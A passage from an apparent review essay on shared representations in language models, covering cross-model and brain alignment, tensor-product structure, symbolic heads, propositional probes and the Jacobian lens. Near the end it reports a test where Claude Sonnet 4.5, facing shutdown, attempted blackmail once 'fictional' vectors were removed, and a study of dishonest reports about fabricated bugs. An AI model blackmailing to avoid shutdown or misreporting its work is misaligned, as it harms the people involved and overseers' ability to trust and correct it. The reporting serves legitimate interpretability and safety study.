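Here v runs over the remaining words, and s(w, v) is the cosine similarity between the shifts of w and v in model A. For example, the shift of "violin" in model A might have a similarity of 0.8 to that of "guitar" and 0.2 to that of "hammer". If "guitar" shifts by (1, 2) in model B and "hammer" by (3, 0), the prediction for "violin" in B is 0.8 × (1, 2) + 0.2 × (3, 0) = (1.4, 1.6). Predictions made with the actual similarities were consistently better than those made with shuffled similarities, which were close to useless.

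The arrangement of the concepts was also similar across models. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at corresponding depths. The models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with word2vec or GloVe, and scrambling the words of the prompts reduced the agreement. Fixed word vectors therefore do not explain all of the agreement, although they explained much of the map in Llama-2. The study covers only English, and the models were trained on similar text, so their agreement may partly reflect that text rather than the world.

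### The hypothesis of one representation of the world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bolder explanation for such agreement. It argues that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and text and images correspond to those shadows.

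Their main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the ten images closest to its image in a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. The alignment score is the share of these neighbors that match. If three of the ten captions belong to three of the ten images, the score is 0.3. Stronger language models had higher scores.

The trend may partly come from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity measures rise with the length of the vectors even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the captions many times to find the scores expected by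 chance, and counted only the similarity above that level.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure. On the nearest-neighbor measure, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

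Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree in detail even on nearest neighbors. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a car may just be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the average share of neighbors that matched between vision and language models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still agreed on 35% to 62% of neighbors. Text and image models therefore form similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

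In reply, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, argue that both sides have measured the wrong thing. Two maps may put a city's landmarks at different places on the page and still agree on the direction from one landmark to another. They rotated the spaces of 44 vision and language models into line and compared the steps between concepts, such as from "cat" to "dog". A score of 1 means perfect agreement:

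| Models compared | Direction of steps between concepts | Position of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| A vision and a language model | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Networks with random weights scored near zero on direction, so training must produce the agreement. The contrast between the columns is weaker evidence, because the position score includes each model's average vector, which can differ for reasons unrelated to meaning and which cancels out when one concept is subtracted from another. The step from "cat" to "dog" is also a difference between broad categories, where Koepke and colleagues already expect agreement. The strong result is for pairs of language models, and it fits what Hu and colleagues found.

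The captions also affect how closely a language model's vectors appear to match images. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) corrects for how much a model's vector changes between different captions of one scene. A small sentence encoder initially matched images better than every 7-billion-parameter language model in the study. After the correction, the encoder fell behind one family of language models on one of the datasets.

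Convergence alone would not show what the vectors are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. If a mental state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights, correlation alone cannot show whether it means "horse" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "horse or cow in the dark" and is always right. Comparing two models does not help, because both could respond to the same mixture. The paper recommends studying what representations do in a task, which is closer to patching than to comparing neighbors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also rejects the Platonic reading, arguing that the reality behind the data is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it.

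### Listeners in three languages

Brains are built very differently from language models, so a match between them would be harder to attribute to similar engineering. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats such comparisons as a test of the convergence hypothesis, because better models should match brains more closely if brains share the representation that models are approaching.

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). The audiobook lasted a little over an hour and a half. The scans measured blood oxygen levels throughout the brain, which rise where neurons are more active. The researchers matched 1,649 sentences across the three versions.

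They took vectors for the text from three versions of BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, with each version trained on only one of the languages. They rotated one model's space to fit another's using half of the sentences, then compared the vectors for the other half. The average correlation was 0.115 higher than for untrained networks. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last. The overlap is small, but no two models were trained on the same language.

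For each small block of a listener's brain, the team then fitted a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in a word's vector:

predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

The researchers fitted the weights on eight of the book's nine parts and predicted brain activity during the ninth, allowing for the delay in blood flow. For example, they used weights fitted to an English listener to predict activity for each sentence, then compared this prediction with the average activity of the French or Chinese listeners during the same sentence.

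The predictions also worked for the other languages, in much the same brain areas as predictions within one language. The maps of where the two kinds of prediction worked had a correlation of 0.974, though this doesn't measure how accurate the predictions were. Predictions across languages were slightly weaker overall, especially in areas that process the sounds of speech.

The match also depends partly on the particular language. In a second experiment, Zada and colleagues used a multilingual BERT and replaced the listener's language with translations into 57 others. The closer a language's vectors were to those of the listener's own, the better they predicted the listener's brain activity (the correlation was 0.869 for English listeners and 0.786 for French listeners). All of these results come from one children's book, whose translators were trying to preserve the meaning, so the languages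 probably look more alike than they would in ordinary use.

### Language areas and reasoning areas

A vector could match brain activity while someone follows a story without matching any of the brain activity involved in reasoning. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) sets out the evidence for separating language from reasoning. A network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly when people understand or produce sentences. It responds little when they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles, which engage other areas. Some people with severe damage to the language network can barely speak or understand speech but can still do arithmetic and reason about causes.

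This is a serious objection to treating the brain results as evidence of thought. The predictions were strongest in areas associated with language and with following a story, and the participants only had to listen to the book, not draw conclusions that it left unstated.

One reply is that the match extends beyond the language network. The predictions also worked across languages in the posterior medial cortex, part of the default-mode network, a set of regions that helps people follow a narrative. Following a narrative requires keeping track of characters and events as well as decoding sentences. But like the language network, these regions are not the ones that respond most to logic puzzles, so the reply only partly answers the objection.

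Zada and colleagues speculate that much of human thought moves through a continuous space of neural activity and is put into words only when people speak, aloud or silently. Some people still reason well after losing their language, which fits the idea that thought does not need words but fits less well with the idea that thought takes place in the brain areas that language models match best.

The separation does not count against vectors as a format for thought, because concepts outside the language network could also be vectors. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024) argues that vectors can account for the similarities, features and relations of human concepts. Its lead author, Piantadosi, is also one of the three scientists who argue for the separation.

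A language model need not have the same divisions as the human brain. In Llama, for example, the same neurons handle plain sums and questions about months. A match with the brain's language areas therefore cannot establish either that a model only processes language or that it thinks.

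## Who did what to whom in a single vector

Most vectors that researchers have compared across languages and models stand for single concepts, such as "mill" or "violin". A thought usually combines several concepts, and its meaning depends on how they combine. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They observed that anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats, a property of thought that philosophers call systematicity.

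A tourist with a phrase book may be able to say that the train is waiting for the ferry without knowing how to say that the ferry is waiting for the train. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts, unlike memorized phrases, have reusable parts. Someone who thinks that cats chase dogs puts "cats" in one role and "dogs" in another, and so can also think that dogs chase cats.

As the essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* recounts, they concluded that a neural network could model higher thought only by implementing a system of symbols. Without reusable parts, a network might learn one of the two thoughts and not the other, and would have both only by luck. If it did have such parts, it would be another way of building a language of thought, and its symbols would explain why it could have both thoughts.

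### Multiplying words by roles

Adding up word vectors, as with word2vec, cannot produce systematic thoughts because the sum ignores order, so 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 get the same vector. Cognitive scientists call the task of representing such cases differently the binding problem.

One way to record who did what to whom is to give each word a separate vector for each role, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. Swapping the subject and object of a sentence then changes the sum of its vectors. But a model with 50,000 words and 100 roles would need five million vectors. Nothing would connect cats-as-subject with cats-as-object, so a model could also have one and lack the other.

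Paul Smolensky proposed a different solution in 1987, called tensor product representations. Each word has one vector and each role has one vector, and the model binds them by multiplication. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second and arranges the results in a grid. Suppose that

- cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1)
- subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1)

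Then cats ⊗ subject is a grid with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and dogs ⊗ object has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Adding them gives the grid for "cats chase dogs". (The verb would need a third word and a third role, and it is the same in both sentences.) The two sentences now differ:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

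Multiplying each row of a grid by the subject vector shows who is doing the chasing. The first grid gives 1 and 0, the vector for cats, and the second gives 0 and 1, the vector for dogs.

The words can still be recovered when the role vectors are not at right angles. If the object vector were (0.6, 0.8), the grid for "cats chase dogs" would have the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the subject vector would give (1, 0.6), which is cats with some dogs mixed in. Multiplying it by (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly (1, 0), because the dot product of that vector is 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Such a vector exists as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. A model with more roles than dimensions can only recover the words approximately.

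The Othello probe used the same mathematics to tie a vector for each square to a vector for each state, but squares and states never swap roles.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a team that includes Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks arrive at such representations without anyone designing them to. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a network's vectors with

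E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector of a word or other element, and each r is the vector of its role. W stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it, to fit the network's own space. The transformed numbers look meaningless to a person, but a later layer could easily undo the transformation.

The researchers choose the elements and roles, and training finds the numbers. They then replace the network's own vector with E and run the rest of the network. If the output is still correct, the equation has captured what the network needed.

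The first tests used small networks that reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks still gave the right list at least 99.98% of the time after the replacement. When every letter had the same role, the replacement failed. Roles based on a letter's neighbors also did worse, although there were 729 of them and only 21 positions counted from both ends. Having many adjustable numbers is therefore not enough for a good fit.

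The equation is also quite restrictive. If roles are positions counted from the left, it requires that

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

The subtraction and addition change only the first letter, much as king − man + woman changes only the gender. This rule would not hold if the network's encodings of different lists were unrelated.

When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order does not matter, the version with a single role fit reasonably well. The networks seem to encode order strongly only when the task requires it.

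### A sentence in a period

A language model has an activation at every token, so it is not obvious which one should represent a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the one at the period, because the period is the first token after all the words. They studied seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

A separate network was first trained to write out the sentence from the period's activation alone. It never made a mistake on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", whichever model or layer the activation came from, so a single vector can record who helped whom. It usually reproduced more than half of the more complicated sentences word for word.

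Using the roles of subject, verb and object, DISCOVER reproduced the activations for the simple sentences well enough to keep accuracy perfect. For complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. This suggests that the vector at the period is closer to a record of the words in order than to an analysis of the sentence, and so less abstract than one would want a thought to be.

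The separate network often did better with the equation's version of an activation than with the real activations it had trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy on complicated sentences rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's own activations follow the equation only roughly, and that the equation removes the noise.

These results do not show that the language models use the structure, since a different network was doing the reading.

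### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

To test for use, McCoy and colleagues put the equation's vectors back into GPT-OSS itself. They gave the model six tasks in four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** working out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters".
- **Code:** giving the result of a short Python program that changes a list of letters.
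- **Language:** making a sentence passive, putting it into the present tense or turning it into a question.

They left the instructions and worked examples unchanged because they were the same in every prompt. They replaced the activations in all 25 layers at every position from the first token that varied onward. The model then had to answer from the equation version of the problem.

Its accuracy hardly changed. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. (The model's own accuracy was above 90% on every task except logic, where it was 76%.)

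In the version that worked best, each activation recorded its own token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "poet" would contain "spy" in a role that means roughly "the subject, as seen from the object". Versions that recorded only the activation's own token did worse. The best roles were also specific to the task, such as "second letter in list x" for code.

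### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

Replacing everything at once does not show that the model treats the parts as parts. McCoy and colleagues therefore edited one part at a time. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the edit is

new activation = old activation − v(clever, describing the subject) + v(clever, describing the object)

The two vectors come from the fitted equation. The edit slightly changes every number in the activation. The researchers repeat it at each later token that should also hold a record of "clever". The network should then behave as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

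In GPT-OSS, edits that moved an adjective in this way worked 98% of the time on the present-tense task. Moving a whole clause, such as "who the painters admire", worked 95.8% of the time, even though the answer then also needed a plural verb instead of a singular one. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. The success rate averaged 90.3% across 31 types of edit.

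Editing only the activation at a word worked almost as well for changing which word fills a role, but much less well for moving a word to another role. A word's identity is mostly stored at the word itself, while its role is spread over the tokens that follow.

An edit that seems to move "clever" from subject to object might really be moving it from second place to fifth. To rule this out, the researchers used pairs of sentences like these:

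1. "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
2. "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian takes the word from fifth place to eighth, but in the first it moves to the object of the verb and in the second it moves away from the object. If the edits only changed word order, the edit for one sentence should work on the other. With sentences like these, the other sentence's edit worked at most 7% of the time, whereas the right edit worked at least 94% of the time. The difference was smaller for sentences with "who" clauses, where the wrong edit sometimes worked in more than half of the cases, so word order may still play some part there.

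### Word-role pairs that the equation has not seen

The equation could still be equivalent to a list of five million separate vectors. With enough adjustable numbers, it can store cats-as-subject and cats-as-object as unrelated items and be just as accurate.

McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some word-role pairs out when they fitted the equation. For example, the fitting data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the model builds each pair from a word and a role, the equation can predict the missing vector from its parts. If the pairs are separate items, matching the leftover words to the empty slots is guesswork. With three missing pairs there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, so a guess would be right one time in six.

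The equation did much better than guessing for the periods of all seven models, except sometimes at the first layer. The same was true of every task in GPT-OSS except arithmetic, one of the six. The team also ran the test on two networks they had built to have known structures. The equation generalized to new pairs in the network that combined words with roles, but failed in the one that stored each pair separately.

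This result depends on a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary. For the periods, the equation failed completely on sentences full of unseen pairs until the researchers added the penalty, which raised accuracy to between 86% and 90% in the three models on which they tuned it. A penalty cannot create a regularity that is missing from the activations, but the need for one shows that fitting the equation does not reveal this regularity by default.

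McCoy and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits. The researchers have to propose the roles, and a successful equation may contain more information than the model does. The equation describes the vectors without explaining how the model produces them, since a transformer has no built-in step that computes a tensor product. A short conventional program could also do all the tasks perfectly, which is not true of most of what people do with language.

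### Attention heads that work with variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the process that the equation leaves out. They gave Llama3-70B sequences of words that followed one of two patterns, ABA (as in "lamp fish lamp") or ABB (as in "fish lamp lamp"). After two complete examples, the model had to finish a third, and did so correctly 95% of the time. The words were chosen at random, so associations between them could not help the model.

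The attention part of each layer consists of many heads, each of which makes its own choice of which earlier positions to take information from. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head that work in sequence:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the last word of an example with the earlier ones. When they find a match, they pass on mainly where the matching word stood, and little about which word it was. "Lamp" in "lamp fish lamp" is then marked as an A.
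2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, look back at how the complete examples ended and predict that another A comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example.

The key experiment used pairs of prompts with the same answer. A shortened version would be:

- "lamp fish lamp, rope moon …" (ABA, so the answer is "rope")
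- "fish lamp lamp, moon rope …" (ABB, so the answer is also "rope")

The researchers copied a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the head passed on the word "rope", nothing should change, because both prompts lead to "rope". If it passed on the instruction to repeat the second word, the first prompt should lead to "moon". Copying the output of the first two kinds of head raised the score of "moon" relative to "rope". Copying the output of the third kind affected which word the model produced.

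Switching off any of the three kinds of head quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to switch off almost all the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The second kind had little overlap with ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. The researchers later found similar heads in three families of models, with less clear results in GPT-2. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn such patterns.

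The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still carry some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

### Reading out whole propositions

A simple sentence such as "Greg is a nurse" also requires binding if it is followed by "Laura is a physicist." In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) recovered such statements from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Llama 2.

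Their method relies on an earlier discovery by Feng and Steinhardt, that an activation can contain a kind of tag in addition to the meaning of its word. After "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the activations are roughly

- at "Alice": v(Alice) + first name tag
- at "Laos": v(Laos) + first country tag
- at "Bob": v(Bob) + second name tag
- at "Peru": v(Peru) + second country tag

Exchanging the tags on the two names makes the model treat Alice as the one who lives in Peru, so the model uses them.

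A propositional probe first runs simple probes that detect names, countries, jobs and foods. It then attaches each country, job or food to the name whose tag matches it best, and outputs statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). Feng and colleagues built the probes using rigid template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. On both, their scores were within 10% of those from asking the model directly.

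Feng and colleagues found that the statements the probes recovered were more faithful to the text than the model's replies in three settings: when the prompt included misleading instructions, when hidden triggers from training manipulated the model, and when gender stereotypes distorted its answers. The model can apparently encode that Greg is the nurse and still give an answer that fits the stereotype.

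This kind of binding is simpler than the kind that "cats chase dogs" requires. A matching tag shows that Alice and Laos belong together, and it is clear which lives in the other. Such tags would not distinguish "Alice taught Bob" from "Bob taught Alice", and Feng and colleagues leave such roles to future work. The tags also work only if the words have separate activations. Adding the four activations above into a single vector would lose the information about who lives where, because swapping the tags would not change the sum.

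### Where binding fails

A longer text may contain more facts than one activation can consistently represent. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used descriptions of seven boxes whose contents change. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes at the final token did not find a consistent record of what was in all the boxes. The model may instead retrieve the contents of a particular box from the earlier text when needed, as a person might reread a page. If so, no single vector holds the whole situation.

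Networks often fail to use known words in new roles, which is a more serious problem for the systematicity argument. In a 2020 study cited by McCoy and colleagues, Kim and Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into descriptions of their meaning. When "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in the training sentences, the networks often made mistakes on sentences where it was the object. A thinker of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn describe would not have this difficulty.

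This is compatible with DISCOVER's success on unseen pairs, because those pairs were new only to the equation. GPT-OSS's training data must have included scientists as subjects many times. The test shows that the model's vectors for familiar pairs have a common structure, but not that it could construct the right vector for a pair absent from its training data.

McCoy and colleagues use word2vec to explain how a network could have orderly vectors without being able to extend the pattern to cases missing from its training text. The vector for "queen" is close to king − man + woman because training moved it there. If the training text had never contained "queen", that position would have been empty. Similarly, a network might have orderly vectors for "hedgehog" as a subject and as an object only because it had read about hedgehogs in both roles.

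### Symbols, approximations or a learned skill

Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a neural network could implement a language of thought, and the results could be read as showing that language models do so. The models' vectors behave as though they contain words in roles, and some of their attention heads handle variables. Yang and colleagues say their findings can be seen as vindicating the view that thinking needs symbols of some kind, whether innate or learned. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) translated symbolic programs exactly into specially built transformers, so transformers can process symbols in principle. But they point out that this result concerns what transformers can compute rather than what they learn.

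McCoy and colleagues prefer Smolensky's 1988 view that networks approximate symbol systems without fully implementing them. Edits that work 90% of the time fit this view better than the view that networks implement symbol systems exactly. Following rules only approximately may also be useful, because it lets a system take account of exceptions and shades of meaning, which make up much of ordinary language.

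A defender of the language of thought could reply that a tensor product, unlike a sentence, doesn't contain its words as separate pieces, and that pieces that aren't there cannot explain anything. Every number in the vector depends on all the words at once, and a word can be recovered only by multiplying by the right role. The edits are a good answer because subtracting one word in one role changes the model's behavior as removing a piece should. The parts therefore have their own effects, even though no particular numbers belong to them.

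The harder problem for the approximate view is that systematicity was supposed to be guaranteed. If a model can represent both thoughts only because its training text contained the words in both roles, its systematicity comes from its training, and the hedgehog errors occur where that training was insufficient.

*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* questions whether people are so different. It argues that people learn with effort to manipulate symbols, largely by using external ones such as written equations, and come to do some of this in their heads. People learning something new in an experiment may follow the systematic pattern only 70% to 90% of the time. In an experiment by the essayist, people who had worked through examples of an unfamiliar algebraic structure did little better than chance on questions about its general rules. Even professional mathematicians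 publish faulty proofs.

According to the essay, the same pattern appears in AI. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system that reasoned in the formal proof language Lean reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. On this reading, symbols are tools that an intelligent system can learn to use, rather than the basis of its intelligence.

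This argument is persuasive about algebra but much less so about simple events, since people can understand that dogs might chase cats without any training with equations. The ABA and ABB patterns in Yang and colleagues' experiment come from research on seven-month-old infants, who can already tell such patterns apart. The infant results make it unlikely that people learn all rule-like thinking from writing things down, though they don't show that symbols are innate.

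The models may get their structure from language. Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects, because language describes situations compactly. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, little more than 30 seconds of low-quality video. If Rothschild is right, neural networks are a good architecture for reasoning partly because people had already described the world in symbols. McCoy and colleagues also raise the possibility that symbolic structure emerges only when a network trains on data that a symbolic system produced. Their small networks developed vectors with parts in roles without training on sentences, but they did train on lists of letters, which are also symbols.

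## Unspoken steps on the way to an answer

A person completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" will probably think of a spider before the number eight, though neither the sentence nor the answer mentions spiders. A language model might reach 8 in the same two steps, or it might have learned a direct association between "legs", "webs" and "8", which would not require any internal representation of a spider.

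In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried this prompt on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a new tool called the Jacobian lens, they found "spider" in the activations of the middle layers. When they replaced the part of each activation that encoded "spider" with the corresponding part for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

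Anthropic researchers had reported a similar result in 2025. When an earlier Claude model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". That method required a large trained dictionary of directions and a separate analysis of each prompt. The Jacobian lens requires only one table of numbers per layer, so it makes hidden steps much easier to look for.

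### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens, which researchers used to look for English words inside multilingual models, assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first converts the activation into the coordinates of the last layer.

Suppose a researcher makes a tiny change to the activation at one position in layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry records how much one number in a final activation changes per unit of change in one number at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over a thousand prompts:

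J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or any later one. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this table and apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

W is the table of output vectors, and "norm" rescales the numbers before the model computes its scores. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary. The highest-ranked tokens are the ones that such an activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

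To illustrate the conversion, suppose that activations have only two numbers. Let the output vectors be (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "carpet", and let the activation h be (1, 3). With the rescaling left out, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 and "carpet" a score of 3. Now suppose that the later layers, on average, swap the two coordinates, so J has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Then J × h = (3, 1), which gives "spider" a score of 3 and "carpet" a score of 1. The direction for "spider" at this layer is therefore (0, 1). Gurnee and colleagues call such a direction a J-lens vector, and each layer has one for every token.

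Averaging over prompts removes effects that are specific to one context. In the prompt about webs, strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely, but in most other texts it has no such effect. Including later positions helps find ideas that the model won't mention immediately. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" on reading "Michael Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

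Another tool, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from its earlier activations. It is better than the J-lens at prediction but worse at finding hidden steps. On a prompt with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from about a third of the way through the network. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a large enough mixture of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the mixture to a few vectors, usually no more than 25, and allow no negative amounts:

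h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₂₅v₂₅ + remainder

The J-space is the set of all points that such mixtures can produce. The J-space part of an activation is the point in this set nearest to it, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. In the prompt about webs, v₁ might be the vector for "spider" and v₂ the vector for "legs". The J-space part accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

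The word lists make sense mainly in the middle of the network, from about 38% to 92% of the way through. Before that they are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they show the next word. The middle layers' lists can include words unrelated to what the model is writing. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was at the top of the list in several layers as the model copied the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven".

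The concept appeared most often when the model was told to think about it, less often when the model was told to ignore it, and least often when it wasn't mentioned. People have a similar problem when someone tells them not to think of a white bear.

### Swapping the hidden step

A swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant", then

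3 × v(spider) + 0 × v(ant) + the rest

becomes

0 × v(spider) + 3 × v(ant) + the rest

Gurnee and colleagues did this at every position for 50 two-step questions, choosing a random replacement from the same category as the hidden step. The model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

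Sonnet 4.5 seems to use the hidden step before it has computed the answer. Swapping the hidden step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8" for "6", by a median of about 17%. If the vector for "spider" already contained some "8", and the vector for "ant" some "6", swapping the animals would exchange the answers directly, and both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

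The researchers also tested whether the J-space part matters more than the remainder. They built a vector for each hidden step without using the lens. To do this, they averaged activations from prompts that implied the step in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the hidden steps. The J-space part typically explained only 10% to 15% of such a vector's variance. Over 90 questions, swapping that part produced the new answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder.

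Even the 28% success rate may depend on the J-space, because later layers could compute the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. So an ordinary probe for "spider" could get most of its signal from a part of the activation that contributes little to the answer.

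### Sums, rhymes and decisions

Some questions have more than one hidden step. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42, and 49 reached the top of the J-lens's list at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Patching activations at those layers confirmed that the order matters to the computation.

A hidden word can also be one the model plans to write later. Given "The soldier marched into the night," as the first line of a couplet, the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." "Fight" was already in the J-space at the start of the second line. Replacing it there with "light" made the line end in "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

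In another test, the model had to repeat its last choice between A and B if the outcome had made it happy, and consider switching if the outcome had made it sad. It could reply only with a letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case, and swapping these contents reversed the choice in both cases. Nanda finds this example especially convincing because there is no obvious reason for the model to store a decision at a period unless it will use the decision later. The example also looks more like an inference than the spider example, because the outcome gives a reason for the choice.

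The hidden step can be in a different language from the answer. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English word "big" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This would be expected if the languages share concepts in a space biased towards English. Nanda cautions that the English and Chinese vectors for a word may overlap, and that the lens may favor English words because they are more common.

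A model's unspoken assessment of its situation can also affect its behavior. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space early on. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the vectors for words like these. Nanda points out that the removal also makes the model less likely to write that the situation is a test, which could itself change what it does next.

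If a model's silent reasoning depends on words it could say, training it to say different words should change how it acts even when it doesn't say them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by interrupting Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asking it to reflect, and training it only on the reflections. It was not asked to reflect in later tests, but its dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs still fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. Removing the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test of deception, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement. Nanda notes that other theories of how models work could also have predicted that this training would help.

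### One concept in many questions

Othello-GPT used its representation of the board for little besides choosing moves. To test whether Claude can use one concept more widely, Gurnee and colleagues asked it for the capital, language and continent of France. When they replaced its internal representation of "France" with the one for "China", the same replacement changed every answer to the correct one for China.

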